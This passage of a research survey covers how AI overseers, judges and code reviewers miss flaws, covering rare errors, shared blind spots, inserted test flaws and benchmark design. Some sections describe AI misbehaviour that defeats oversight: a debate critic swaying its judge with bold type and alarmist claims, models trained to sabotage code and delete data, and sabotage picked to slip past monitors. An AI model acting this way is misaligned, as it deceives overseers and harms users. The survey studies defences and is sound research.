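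Training on the judge's verdicts gave lower peak accuracy than training on the true answers. Adding an opponent that criticised each solution before the verdict closed about 45% of that gap. But the opponent also learned to sway the judge with bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs, accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of its criticism. The judge always read whole solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether scoring each step would have worked better.

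A debate can mislead as a whole even when every claim in it is accurate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can choose which true claims to present, in what order and how to frame them. In their mathematical model, biases too small to affect who wins can add up over many rounds and convey a good deal of information to the judge about a matter not under debate.

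Barnes and Christiano saw a simpler version of this in their earlier experiments. Some debaters made claims that were each correct but together implied something false, and their opponents could challenge only one claim at a time. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything both sides had said in that round. Opponents could then attack the implication directly, but the judge had to weigh all the claims in the round together.

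## What helps an overseer notice, and what gets in the way?

An overseer can miss a flaw because it saw too little of the work, because nothing prompted it to use its relevant knowledge, because it relied on its own reading, or because it shares a blind spot with the author. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies, and the evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

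### Seeing too little of the work

A reviewer that reads only the changed lines of a program can't see how they conflict with the rest. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5 reviewing only the changed lines with GPT-5 when it could also search the whole repository and run code. With only the changed lines, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. With search and execution, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved the results again. A lower threshold for flagging issues would have increased both catches and false alarms, so the model had become better at telling real problems from false ones. The comparison doesn't show whether search or execution mattered more, because the model gained both at once.

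OpenAI also chose to let some bugs through. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment that is 50% likely to be right then saves 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average, while one that is 30% likely to be right loses 6 minutes (18 − 10 − 14 = −6). The reviewer should withhold the second comment, even though it will sometimes point to a real bug. Some of the bugs that a deployed reviewer appears to miss may therefore be ones it suspected but didn't report.

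The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. The overall figure in OpenAI's own engineering work is 52.7%. These rates measure how often a comment seemed worth acting on, not how many bugs the reviewer missed. It can also be hard to judge whether a comment is correct. Trębacz and colleagues hired experienced engineers to grade the comments and still found this difficult, and Trębacz describes dismissing comments on her own code, then realizing after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

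In another test, the reviewer had to find known problems with less and less computation. Its recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The problems all came from an earlier review model's comments, which people had confirmed, so the test couldn't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that the earlier model missed.

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) found that access to the repository made less difference. They gave models 200 AI-written patches, half of them correct, along with the official fixes and the tests. The models had to predict whether each patch would give the same test results as the official fix, without running the project's code.

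| Model | Patches only | Plus full text of the changed files | Free to search the repository | Searching with a template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 82% | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 86% | 87.5% | 87% | 93% |

Searching freely hardly helped Opus. Both models improved much more when they also had to fill in a template, stating what each patch changed and tracing each test through the code before reaching a conclusion.

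A Django example shows why access alone may not be enough. Two patches were supposed to print the year 476 as "76". One of them used format(), which normally turns a number into text in Python. A model that was free to search assumed it did so here and declared the patches equivalent. But the file contained its own function called format(), which expects a date, so the patch would crash even though the same line would be correct in most Python files. The template led the model to look up the function's definition.

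On a harder set of 170 pairs of patches, the template raised Opus's accuracy from 78% to 89% but took nearly three times as many steps. Judging by the published percentages, most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Of the 100 pairs that behaved the same, Opus wrongly flagged 22 as different without the template and 7 with it. Of the 70 pairs that behaved differently, it missed 15 without it and 12 with it. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.6 to 2.4, but the template would have done little for someone who mainly wanted to let fewer bad patches through.

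Extra text can even make a reviewer worse. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight leading models on 350 real code changes, and none found more than 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. The models did worse when the prompt included well-organised information about the surrounding code than when it contained only the change. The paper suggests they had trouble telling changed lines from unchanged ones. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reports that context chosen by an automatic search was often irrelevant and barely helped. It argues that agents do better when they look up what they need.

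The best remedy therefore seems to be letting the overseer investigate and requiring it to show what it found. But the reviewers in the Django experiment described earlier could search the project and run code, and they still accepted about half of the wrong patches.

### Having the knowledge but not using it

Suppose a classifier, tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, has an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 90% and a recall of 85%. Each figure is plausible on its own, but they can't all be right, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to calculate the F1 score from these figures, and it did so without objecting. When they asked whether the question had a problem, it explained that the figures conflicted.

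They repeated this comparison on 1,000 faulty science questions. The table shows how often each model recognised the fault.

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint about possible problems | Asked whether there was a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |

Ahn and colleagues also examined 646 cases in which GPT-4 recognised a fault only when asked about it. In about 35% of them, it had gone straight to the arithmetic without considering whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it had answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest. An overseer might similarly check a plan's costs without asking whether the plan would work.

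These models are old. Every test question was also faulty, so a model that always said "yes, there is a problem" would have scored 100%. The large gap between answering and judging could therefore arise partly because models are more willing to report a problem when asked to judge. In the tests with odd photographs and implausible videos, models also explained anomalies they had failed to report, but warning them mostly made them more willing to object.

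Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows that a test without sound questions can be misleading. He took 240 questions that people had asked on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never challenged a false assumption. When prompted to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the faulty questions but also 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the faulty questions and 78% of the sound ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

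Wagner then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity and used it to decide which questions would get the challenging prompt. Llama challenged 42% of the faulty questions and 14% of the sound ones, and Qwen challenged 41% and 16%. This raised d′ from about 0.5 to 0.9 for Llama and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for Qwen. So the models had some useful information that the instruction alone did not bring out, but not enough to make them reliable. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better when asked directly.

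Prompts often have this effect on the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured how changes in wording affected language models' judgements. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16, in no consistent direction. In Jin and Chen's study, more detailed review prompts also mainly shifted the criterion. Longer accounts of an assistant's checking did the same in the study by Chen and colleagues, who had considered whether such accounts would instead lull overseers into missing errors.

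Asking an overseer to work out the expected result before it judges the output may be more effective than telling it to look for anomalies. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of wrong answers when it only checked them, but about 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. It could already solve 93% of the problems, so most of the misses apparently happened because seeing a proposed answer kept it from working out its own.

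Answering first helps only if the overseer's answer is right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that it improved a model's judgements on questions the model could answer correctly and worsened them on the others. The method is also harder to apply when work can take many acceptable forms, such as a patch or a plan. An overseer could still list what a good plan must contain before reading one. For the library, that list would probably include a way to tell new visitors from existing ones, so the overseer could notice if the plan lacked one. None of these experiments tested making such a list first.

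Prompting agents to think ahead has helped modestly in coding. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) measured how often an agent's patch also avoided a defect that developers fixed in a later change. Asking agents to consider edge cases and unstated details raised this rate by 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 for Claude Opus 5, but their task completion rates fell by about 2 points. The review tools built into Codex and Claude Code also helped agents avoid such defects, but they lowered task completion for every model tested, by nearly 15 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Opus avoided the defect but also tidied up other code, which made the original tests fail.

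A model can also notice a problem and not report it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a question with conflicting amounts of yarn. DeepSeek-R1 went over the conflict repeatedly in its reasoning, then gave an ordinary answer that did not mention it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that models working with images often did the same. Asking an overseer to list every concern as well as give a verdict may therefore help, because a person could then see what it dismissed. The Django reviewers, for example, often named the defect in a patch they accepted.

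### Trusting its own reading

A model that predicts what code will do by reading it can be confidently wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found coding tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch, and a model wrote additional tests to reject those patches. An AI judge then decided whether each new test would reject the wrong patch, and Rajan compared its verdicts with what happened when he ran the code. A useful test must pass on the official fix and fail on the wrong patch, so running it on both can show whether the judge was right.

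The judge approved 92 tests. Running the tests could check 61 of these verdicts, and 30 of those 61 were wrong. Fourteen tests failed on the official fix too, and 16 passed on both patches and so blocked nothing. Rajan examined six of the approved tests and found ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path or a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour. When a program first discarded tests that failed on the official fix, the judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that could be checked this way.

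The errors greatly affected the overall result. In the run without that filter, the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 tasks by the judge's verdicts, but execution confirmed only one. The paper's first version, from June 2026, relied on the judge's verdicts and reported 9 of 11 tasks as repaired. Rajan corrected this after adding the execution checks.

The sample is small, and the verdicts come from four runs on the same few tasks. It also counts only the judge's approvals, so the 30 errors out of 61 don't mean half of all its verdicts were wrong. But the judge was already using a semi-formal procedure and voting over several attempts in most runs, so neither precaution was enough. Ugare and Chandra's models also wrongly guessed what a function did from its name. Running the patch would have exposed the format() error at once.

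Running tests could not decide 31 of the 92 verdicts, because a test would not fit into the project, crashed on the official fix, or targeted a patch that would not apply. One of Rajan's scripts also applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and ran the tests without reporting an error. An overseer that trusted those results would have been judging a different patch. Rajan recommends that software stop with an error if a patch does not apply in full, and that a skipped or crashed check count as a failure.

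Running a program is a good way to correct a wrong prediction about what its code does, but not a misunderstanding of what the code is for. Someone still has to choose what to run, and running the program can't show whether an unusual result matters to the people who will use it.

### Sharing the author's blind spots

If the same gap in knowledge causes both an author's mistake and an overseer's failure to notice it, a second reading by a similar model may add little. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. It has the form:

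similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, for an agreement rate of 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

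Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and score still correlated at .35 to .65, depending on the judge. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

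A high score for a similar model suggests that the judge accepts more of its wrong answers, but it could also mean that the judge rejects fewer of its right ones. The similarity measure also comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from code or plans. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, uses a more direct design. Every model checks answers by every other model without knowing which model wrote them, and the analysis considers only wrong answers. This distinguishes a verifier that is more lenient toward its own errors from one that accepts too many errors from every model.

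Later results are mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Independent errors would overlap even less, so the models may still share a blind spot, though the low overlap seems to count against one. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases and at least one is wrong in 36%, an overlap of 11%. At an error rate of 10%, the overlap would be about 5%.

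*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and the correlation persisted with more capable versions. The judges may have shared a weakness, or the human labels may have followed conventions the judges were never given. The paper could not separate these explanations. A benchmark with disputed labels could therefore make good overseers appear to share a weakness.

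A second reviewer from another company can help, though perhaps only because it is a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

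Song's records of the Claude reviews do not include the model's raw output, and he excluded one run because he could not confirm the source of its text. The errors were also planted, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude is especially likely to overlook its own mistakes. At OpenAI, the coding agent and the reviewer are the same model. The faster fall in recall on its own code is consistent with a shared blind spot, but Trębacz and colleagues suggest that this code may simply be harder to check.

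Changing the form of the work may also make errors less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write formal descriptions of what a program should do, either twice in one language or once in each of two very different languages. On one benchmark, both descriptions made the same mistake in 25.2% of same-language pairs and 21.9% of cross-language pairs. On another, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. The reduction is modest, but it doesn't require a second model.

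### Combining local judgements into a test of the whole

Better local checks won't find claims that conflict only when taken together. Huntsman and colleagues proposed a remedy based on sheaves, mathematical structures that record whether local pieces of information agree where they overlap. They compare this to rebuilding a picture from several identical copies, each cut up differently, by joining fragments that match where they overlap.

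Their three claims about a flat earth, from the first section, show how this could work for text. For simplicity, suppose a planet is either flat or round and its sky is either blue or red.

| Claims taken together | Only earth that makes both true |
|---|---|
| The earth is flat; its sky is blue | Flat, with a blue sky |
| Its sky is blue; flat planets have red skies | Round, with a blue sky |
| Flat planets have red skies; the earth is flat | Flat, with a red sky |

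Each pair describes a possible earth, but no earth fits all three descriptions. In sheaf terms, each description is a local section, and the three don't combine into a global section. To find the conflict, an overseer has to record how each pair could be true, not just whether it could.

Huntsman and colleagues suggest translating claims into logical formulas and searching for a combination of facts that satisfies them all. If none exists, a program could look for the combination that satisfies as many of the important claims as possible. It could also calculate a "consistency radius", which measures how far the local pieces are from agreeing. A small radius may only reflect noise in the model's judgements, while a large one points to a conflict that no adjustment will remove. The search can become impossibly slow if too many claims are connected, so someone has to decide which groups of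 claims to check, and a poor choice could leave out the one containing the conflict.

They did not build this global test. Their experiment with ChatGPT covered only the first step, rating pairs of claims. ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes gave the lowest rating to the pair of claims that the earth is flat and that there is conclusive evidence for evolution, although both could logically be true. It apparently rated the claims as contradictory because one of them is false.

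Newer systems also use this idea. *Odyssey* (2026) extracts claims from documents and does not extend a claim to a wider context if the pieces of evidence conflict too much where they overlap. Its guarantees depend on how its designers divide the material and how much conflict they allow, and the guarantees do not show that a claim is true. *PAGR* (2026), which applies sheaves to document retrieval for language models, argues that the global sections themselves should be the test of consistency. It warns against using H¹, another common quantity, because H¹ partly reflects the shape of the network of claims rather than whether the claims agree.

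A method by He and colleagues also repairs sets of claims, but without sheaves. A model judges whether groups of claims are consistent, and an algorithm tries to remove as few claims as possible so that no conflicting group remains. If A, B and C conflict, and C and D conflict, removing C resolves both conflicts. The model's judgements can be wrong and each one costs money, so the method tries to use few of them.

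All of these methods check for disagreement between claims, so they would pass the library's plan unless someone added a claim about what the plan must establish.

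## What changes when bad outputs are rare or deliberate?

In most of the tests described so far, a large share of the items were flawed. In the Django experiment, for example, 55 of the 90 patches were wrong. In ordinary use, an overseer may see only one bad output in hundreds or thousands. Most of its flags will then be false alarms, and if it behaves as people do, it may also miss a larger share of the bad outputs. Some errors may also be deliberate, and these need not resemble the unintentional errors in a test.

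### What a flag is worth

Suppose an overseer has the rates Claude Opus 5.5 had on the Django patches, a hit rate of .55 and a false-alarm rate of .06, and that one output in 1,000 is bad. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 outputs.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Sound | 5,994 | 93,906 | 99,900 |
| Total | 6,049 | 93,951 | 100,000 |

Only 55 of the 6,049 flags (about 0.9%) are right, whereas 30 of 32 were right on the Django patches. The overseer is equally good in both cases, but here there are 999 sound outputs for every bad one. A person who checked every flag would read about 110 flagged outputs for each bad one they found.

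Catching more of the bad outputs would hardly help. If the overseer caught all 100, only 1.6% of its flags would be right. If its threshold were raised until it flagged only one sound output in 1,000, it would catch about 8% of the bad outputs (assuming the usual bell curves), and 93% of its flags would still be wrong. If a second overseer with the same original rates rechecked the flagged outputs, and the two made unrelated errors, about 8% of the remaining flags would be right, but together they would catch only 30% of the bad outputs.

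Security tools based on language models already raise many false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested such tools on whole software projects and used Codex to check thousands of their warnings against the code. False warnings were common enough to limit the tools' practical value. Vulnerable code is rare in most projects, which would help explain the false warnings, though the tools may have other weaknesses.

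Accuracy is a poor guide when bad outputs are this rare. An overseer that passed everything would be 99.9% accurate, while the one in the table is 94% accurate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the hit rate and the share of sound items passed. That gives .745 for the overseer in the table and .5 for one that passes everything. Neither score depends on how rare bad outputs are. This average compares overseers more fairly, but it doesn't show whether their flags are worth reading.

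The number of flags also gives little idea of how many bad outputs there are. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an AI judge of agents that carry out transactions, mentions a standard correction by Rogan and Gladen from 1978:

share of bad outputs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the table, this gives (.06049 − .06) / (.55 − .06), or .001, which is correct. But if the true false-alarm rate were .061 and someone used .06, the estimate would be about three times the true value. The Django reviews covered too few correct patches to estimate the false-alarm rate that precisely.

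### People miss more when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that the miss rate of people searching simulated baggage was about four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar difference among radiologists. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read only those 100 cases in a laboratory, they missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed during screening.

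The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. They wrongly flagged 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the miss rates, these figures imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. The radiologists may have been worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in the clinic, as well as more reluctant to flag a case, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

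Other experiments mostly suggest that rarity only makes people more reluctant to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was about 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

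The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that people were right to find nothing. Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite effect in some classification tasks without feedback, where people broaden a category as examples of it become rarer.

People can also miss rare kinds of target while finding more common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

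Asking several people may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's labels generally reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses when only 10% of the images contained a target. If each person misses a target 55% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of seven people will miss it 61% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an AI overseer that takes a majority vote over several attempts.

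### Does rarity affect AI overseers?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether judges miss a larger share of flawed outputs when those outputs are rare, by mixing the same flawed outputs with few sound ones and then with many. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) comes close, because it inserts faults into records of AI agents' clinical work and reports performance at low error rates as one of its measures. But its main measure compares each faulty record with a correct counterpart, which can't show the effect of rarity.

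Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave models several classic visual search tests, but half of the images in the detection tests contained the target. When the models looked for a red T in a display of 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were right about half the time, no better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. Nearly all the errors were misses, so some models evidently tend to report that the target is absent even when targets are common.

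Some of the reasons people miss rare targets more often may not apply to models. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of these misses to lapses of attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can also get used to pressing the "absent" button. A model that judges each output in a separate session has no memory of earlier sound outputs, so it can't learn from them that flaws are rare.

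Rarity could still affect a model in other ways, though these are conjectures. A prompt might tell the model that bad outputs are rare, and changes in wording often shift a model's criterion. The model might also review many outputs in one session. Training could have a similar effect to feedback, since a model rewarded for correct verdicts on mostly sound work would earn most of its reward by passing sound work.

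### Inserting known flaws

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats partly by showing screeners fake ones. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's belongings, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which may help keep them motivated, and the system measures how many they catch. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system. Screeners with a low hit rate often have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

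The researchers also had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport. Of these, 34% looked unrealistic, either because the object's position or angle looked wrong or because the situation was implausible. The share was 65% when the system had added the object to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it had used a bag. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the inserted threats, but they might catch fewer real ones if they had learned to recognise the unrealistic images. Similarly, some vision-language models had partly learned to detect how a test's makers created a flaw.

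Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that inserted tests can improve detection as well as measure it. Students looked for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 trials that always contained the letter and ended with feedback, the students found the letter more often in the ordinary trials, without a clear rise in false alarms. But when students had to look for either a T or an O and all the added trials contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. It is also uncertain whether inserted tests work better than other safeguards. In the 2016 study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every case.

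For an AI overseer, inserted flaws would be useful mainly for measurement. Finding the 45 missed outputs in the earlier table would require rechecking nearly 94,000. Inserting 200 known flaws would show the hit rate to within about 7 percentage points, but only for the kinds of flaw inserted.

OpenAI used inserted flaws to train and test CriticGPT, an early AI overseer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, although those contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more bugs that did not exist.

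McAleese and colleagues also used bugs that a reviewer had already noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. On this code, raters preferred the models' critiques to people's 63% of the time. The inserted bugs were, on average, more serious and harder for people to find than these natural bugs, but they were less like the errors that models usually make. Neither set measured how well CriticGPT caught natural bugs that people had missed.

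In a further test that came closer to this, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, people who saw its critique agreed that the problem was serious 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found real problems, although seeing a critique may have influenced the ratings. The code in the main tests was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines.

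### Average scores and deliberate errors

An overseer that sees only the output has the same chance of catching an error whether or not the author intended it. But a deliberate author may produce a different mix of errors. Suppose 90% of honest flaws are of a kind that an overseer catches 95% of the time, and the other 10% are of a kind it catches 20% of the time. Its average hit rate is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

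If an author produced only the bad outputs that are harder to catch, the overseer would catch 20% of them. An overseer that scores well on unintentional errors may therefore still miss sabotage.

The average can mislead even without sabotage. AI judges of medical notes were much worse at recognising omissions than added or altered facts, so their hit rate would probably fall if a new note-writing model mostly made omissions. *Catching One in Five* separates defects visible in a single conversation turn from those that appear only across several turns, which can reveal differences that can't be seen in an average. But a test with 100 flaws in the proportions above would contain only about ten of the harder kind. If the overseer caught two of them, its true hit rate for that kind could be between about 3% and 56%.

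Auditors can also count flags across many outputs from one author. At the rates above, 100 sound outputs would get about 6 flags, and 100 bad outputs of the harder kind about 20. But if only one of the 100 were bad, the expected number would still be about 6, so the count alone would not reveal the bad output.

Anthropic faced a similar problem in an audit reported in January 2026. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether the company's pre-deployment checks would detect a model that openly sabotaged its work. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to delete data and break code, among other things, but not to hide it. An automated auditor tested these models and two benign ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results.

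He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. But the automated auditor's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. The auditor had flagged the other two in almost all of the relevant individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

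The benign models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5. But the saboteurs sometimes did harm in coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to find.

Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that carried out only subtle sabotage. They expect harmful actions that look like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect, because an auditor might have to compare average performance over many tasks instead of looking for one incriminating transcript. They had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

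## How should a benchmark for this failure be built?

No experiment described so far can fully show whether AI overseers are specifically weak at catching whole-level flaws (inconsistency, implausibility and omission) or have difficulty catching flaws in general. The plot-hole tests had no local flaws for comparison, and the Django patches mixed both kinds without labels. A benchmark could allow this comparison by planting local and whole-level flaws in the same pieces of work.

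### Four versions of each item

Some scene experiments vary two things at once: which object appears in a room and where it is. A benchmark for AI overseers could likewise vary whether an item has a local flaw and whether it has a whole-level flaw. Suppose a teacher writes a plan for a class trip:

1. Choose the science museum, which closes on Mondays.
2. Collect £6 from each of the 40 pupils, £240 in all.
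3. Book a coach for Tuesday.
4. Ask every pupil to bring a packed lunch.

The local flaw is a wrong total, which can be caught from line 2 alone. The global flaw is that the coach is booked for the day the museum is closed, and catching it requires comparing lines 1 and 3.

| Version | Total in line 2 | Day in line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | £240 | Tuesday |
| Local flaw only | £260 | Tuesday |
| Whole-level flaw only | £240 | Monday |
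| Both flaws | £260 | Monday |

The versions are otherwise identical, so different verdicts can't come from the subject, length or style. Without this matching, the global flaws might end up mostly in technical plans, and an overseer that struggled with technical plans would seem to struggle with global flaws.

An overseer could still learn to treat "Book a coach for Monday" as a sign of an error. The benchmark therefore needs a partner plan with a museum that closes on Tuesdays, where Monday is right and Tuesday is wrong. Each day is then right in one plan and wrong in the other.

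*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of exchange to test whether computer vision systems understand that objects persist. In its films, a screen hides one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two. Joining each beginning to each ending gives two possible films and two impossible ones, in which an object appears or vanishes. The two possible films together contain the same frames as the two impossible ones, so no single frame can reveal the flaw.

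The method also works for code. This program tells a baker when a loaf is ready (sleep() counts in seconds):

```
def baking_time(kg):
    """Minutes needed: 20, plus 30 per kilogram."""
    return 20 + 30 * kg

def ring_after(t):
    """Wait t minutes, then ring the bell."""
    sleep(60 * t)
    ring()

ring_after(baking_time(1.5))
```

The local flaw is a minus sign in place of the plus sign in baking_time, which contradicts the comment just above it. The whole-level flaw is a different ring_after that waits t seconds, with a comment that correctly describes this. Each function is correct by itself, but the bell rings after 65 seconds instead of 65 minutes. In the partner program, baking_time returns seconds, so the seconds version of ring_after is correct and the minutes version would wait 65 hours. Real items would have to be much longer, since leading models would probably catch these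 flaws immediately.

The version with both flaws tests whether the presence of one makes the other harder to catch. If an overseer names the local flaw in 75% of items and the whole-level flaw in 55%, and catching one is independent of catching the other, it should name both in about 41% of the versions with both. A much lower figure would suggest that the overseer stops looking after finding one flaw.

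### The comparison that tests the hypothesis

With four versions of each of 200 base items, the benchmark has 800 items. The main comparison is between the hit rate on the 200 versions with only a local flaw and the hit rate on the 200 with only a whole-level flaw. The false-alarm rate is the same for both because it is measured on the same 200 sound versions.

Suppose an overseer catches 55% of the whole-level flaws. The standard error is √(.55 × .45 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±7 points. If the overseer catches 70% of the local flaws, the gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points if we treat the two sets as unrelated. On the same assumption, a benchmark of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 13 points. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does such power calculations for comparisons between models and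 can allow for items that are hard for both models. If difficulty is similarly shared between the two flawed versions of an item, with a correlation of .3, the detectable gap falls to about 11 points.

The 800 items are not independent evidence, because four versions share each base item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for error bars in this situation. Alternatively, the researchers would repeatedly draw base items at random, each with all its versions and its partner, and recalculate the gap every time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for paraphrased questions, resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare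 results.

A stricter score would give credit only if the overseer judged all four versions correctly. An overseer that flagged everything would be right on 75% of the items but would get no credit under this score. In *PhysMind* (2026), the best system predicted 60% of single scenes correctly but got both scenes right in only 27% of matched pairs, about 4 points better than guessing. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes two video benchmarks with similar scoring rules.

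### Matching the difficulty

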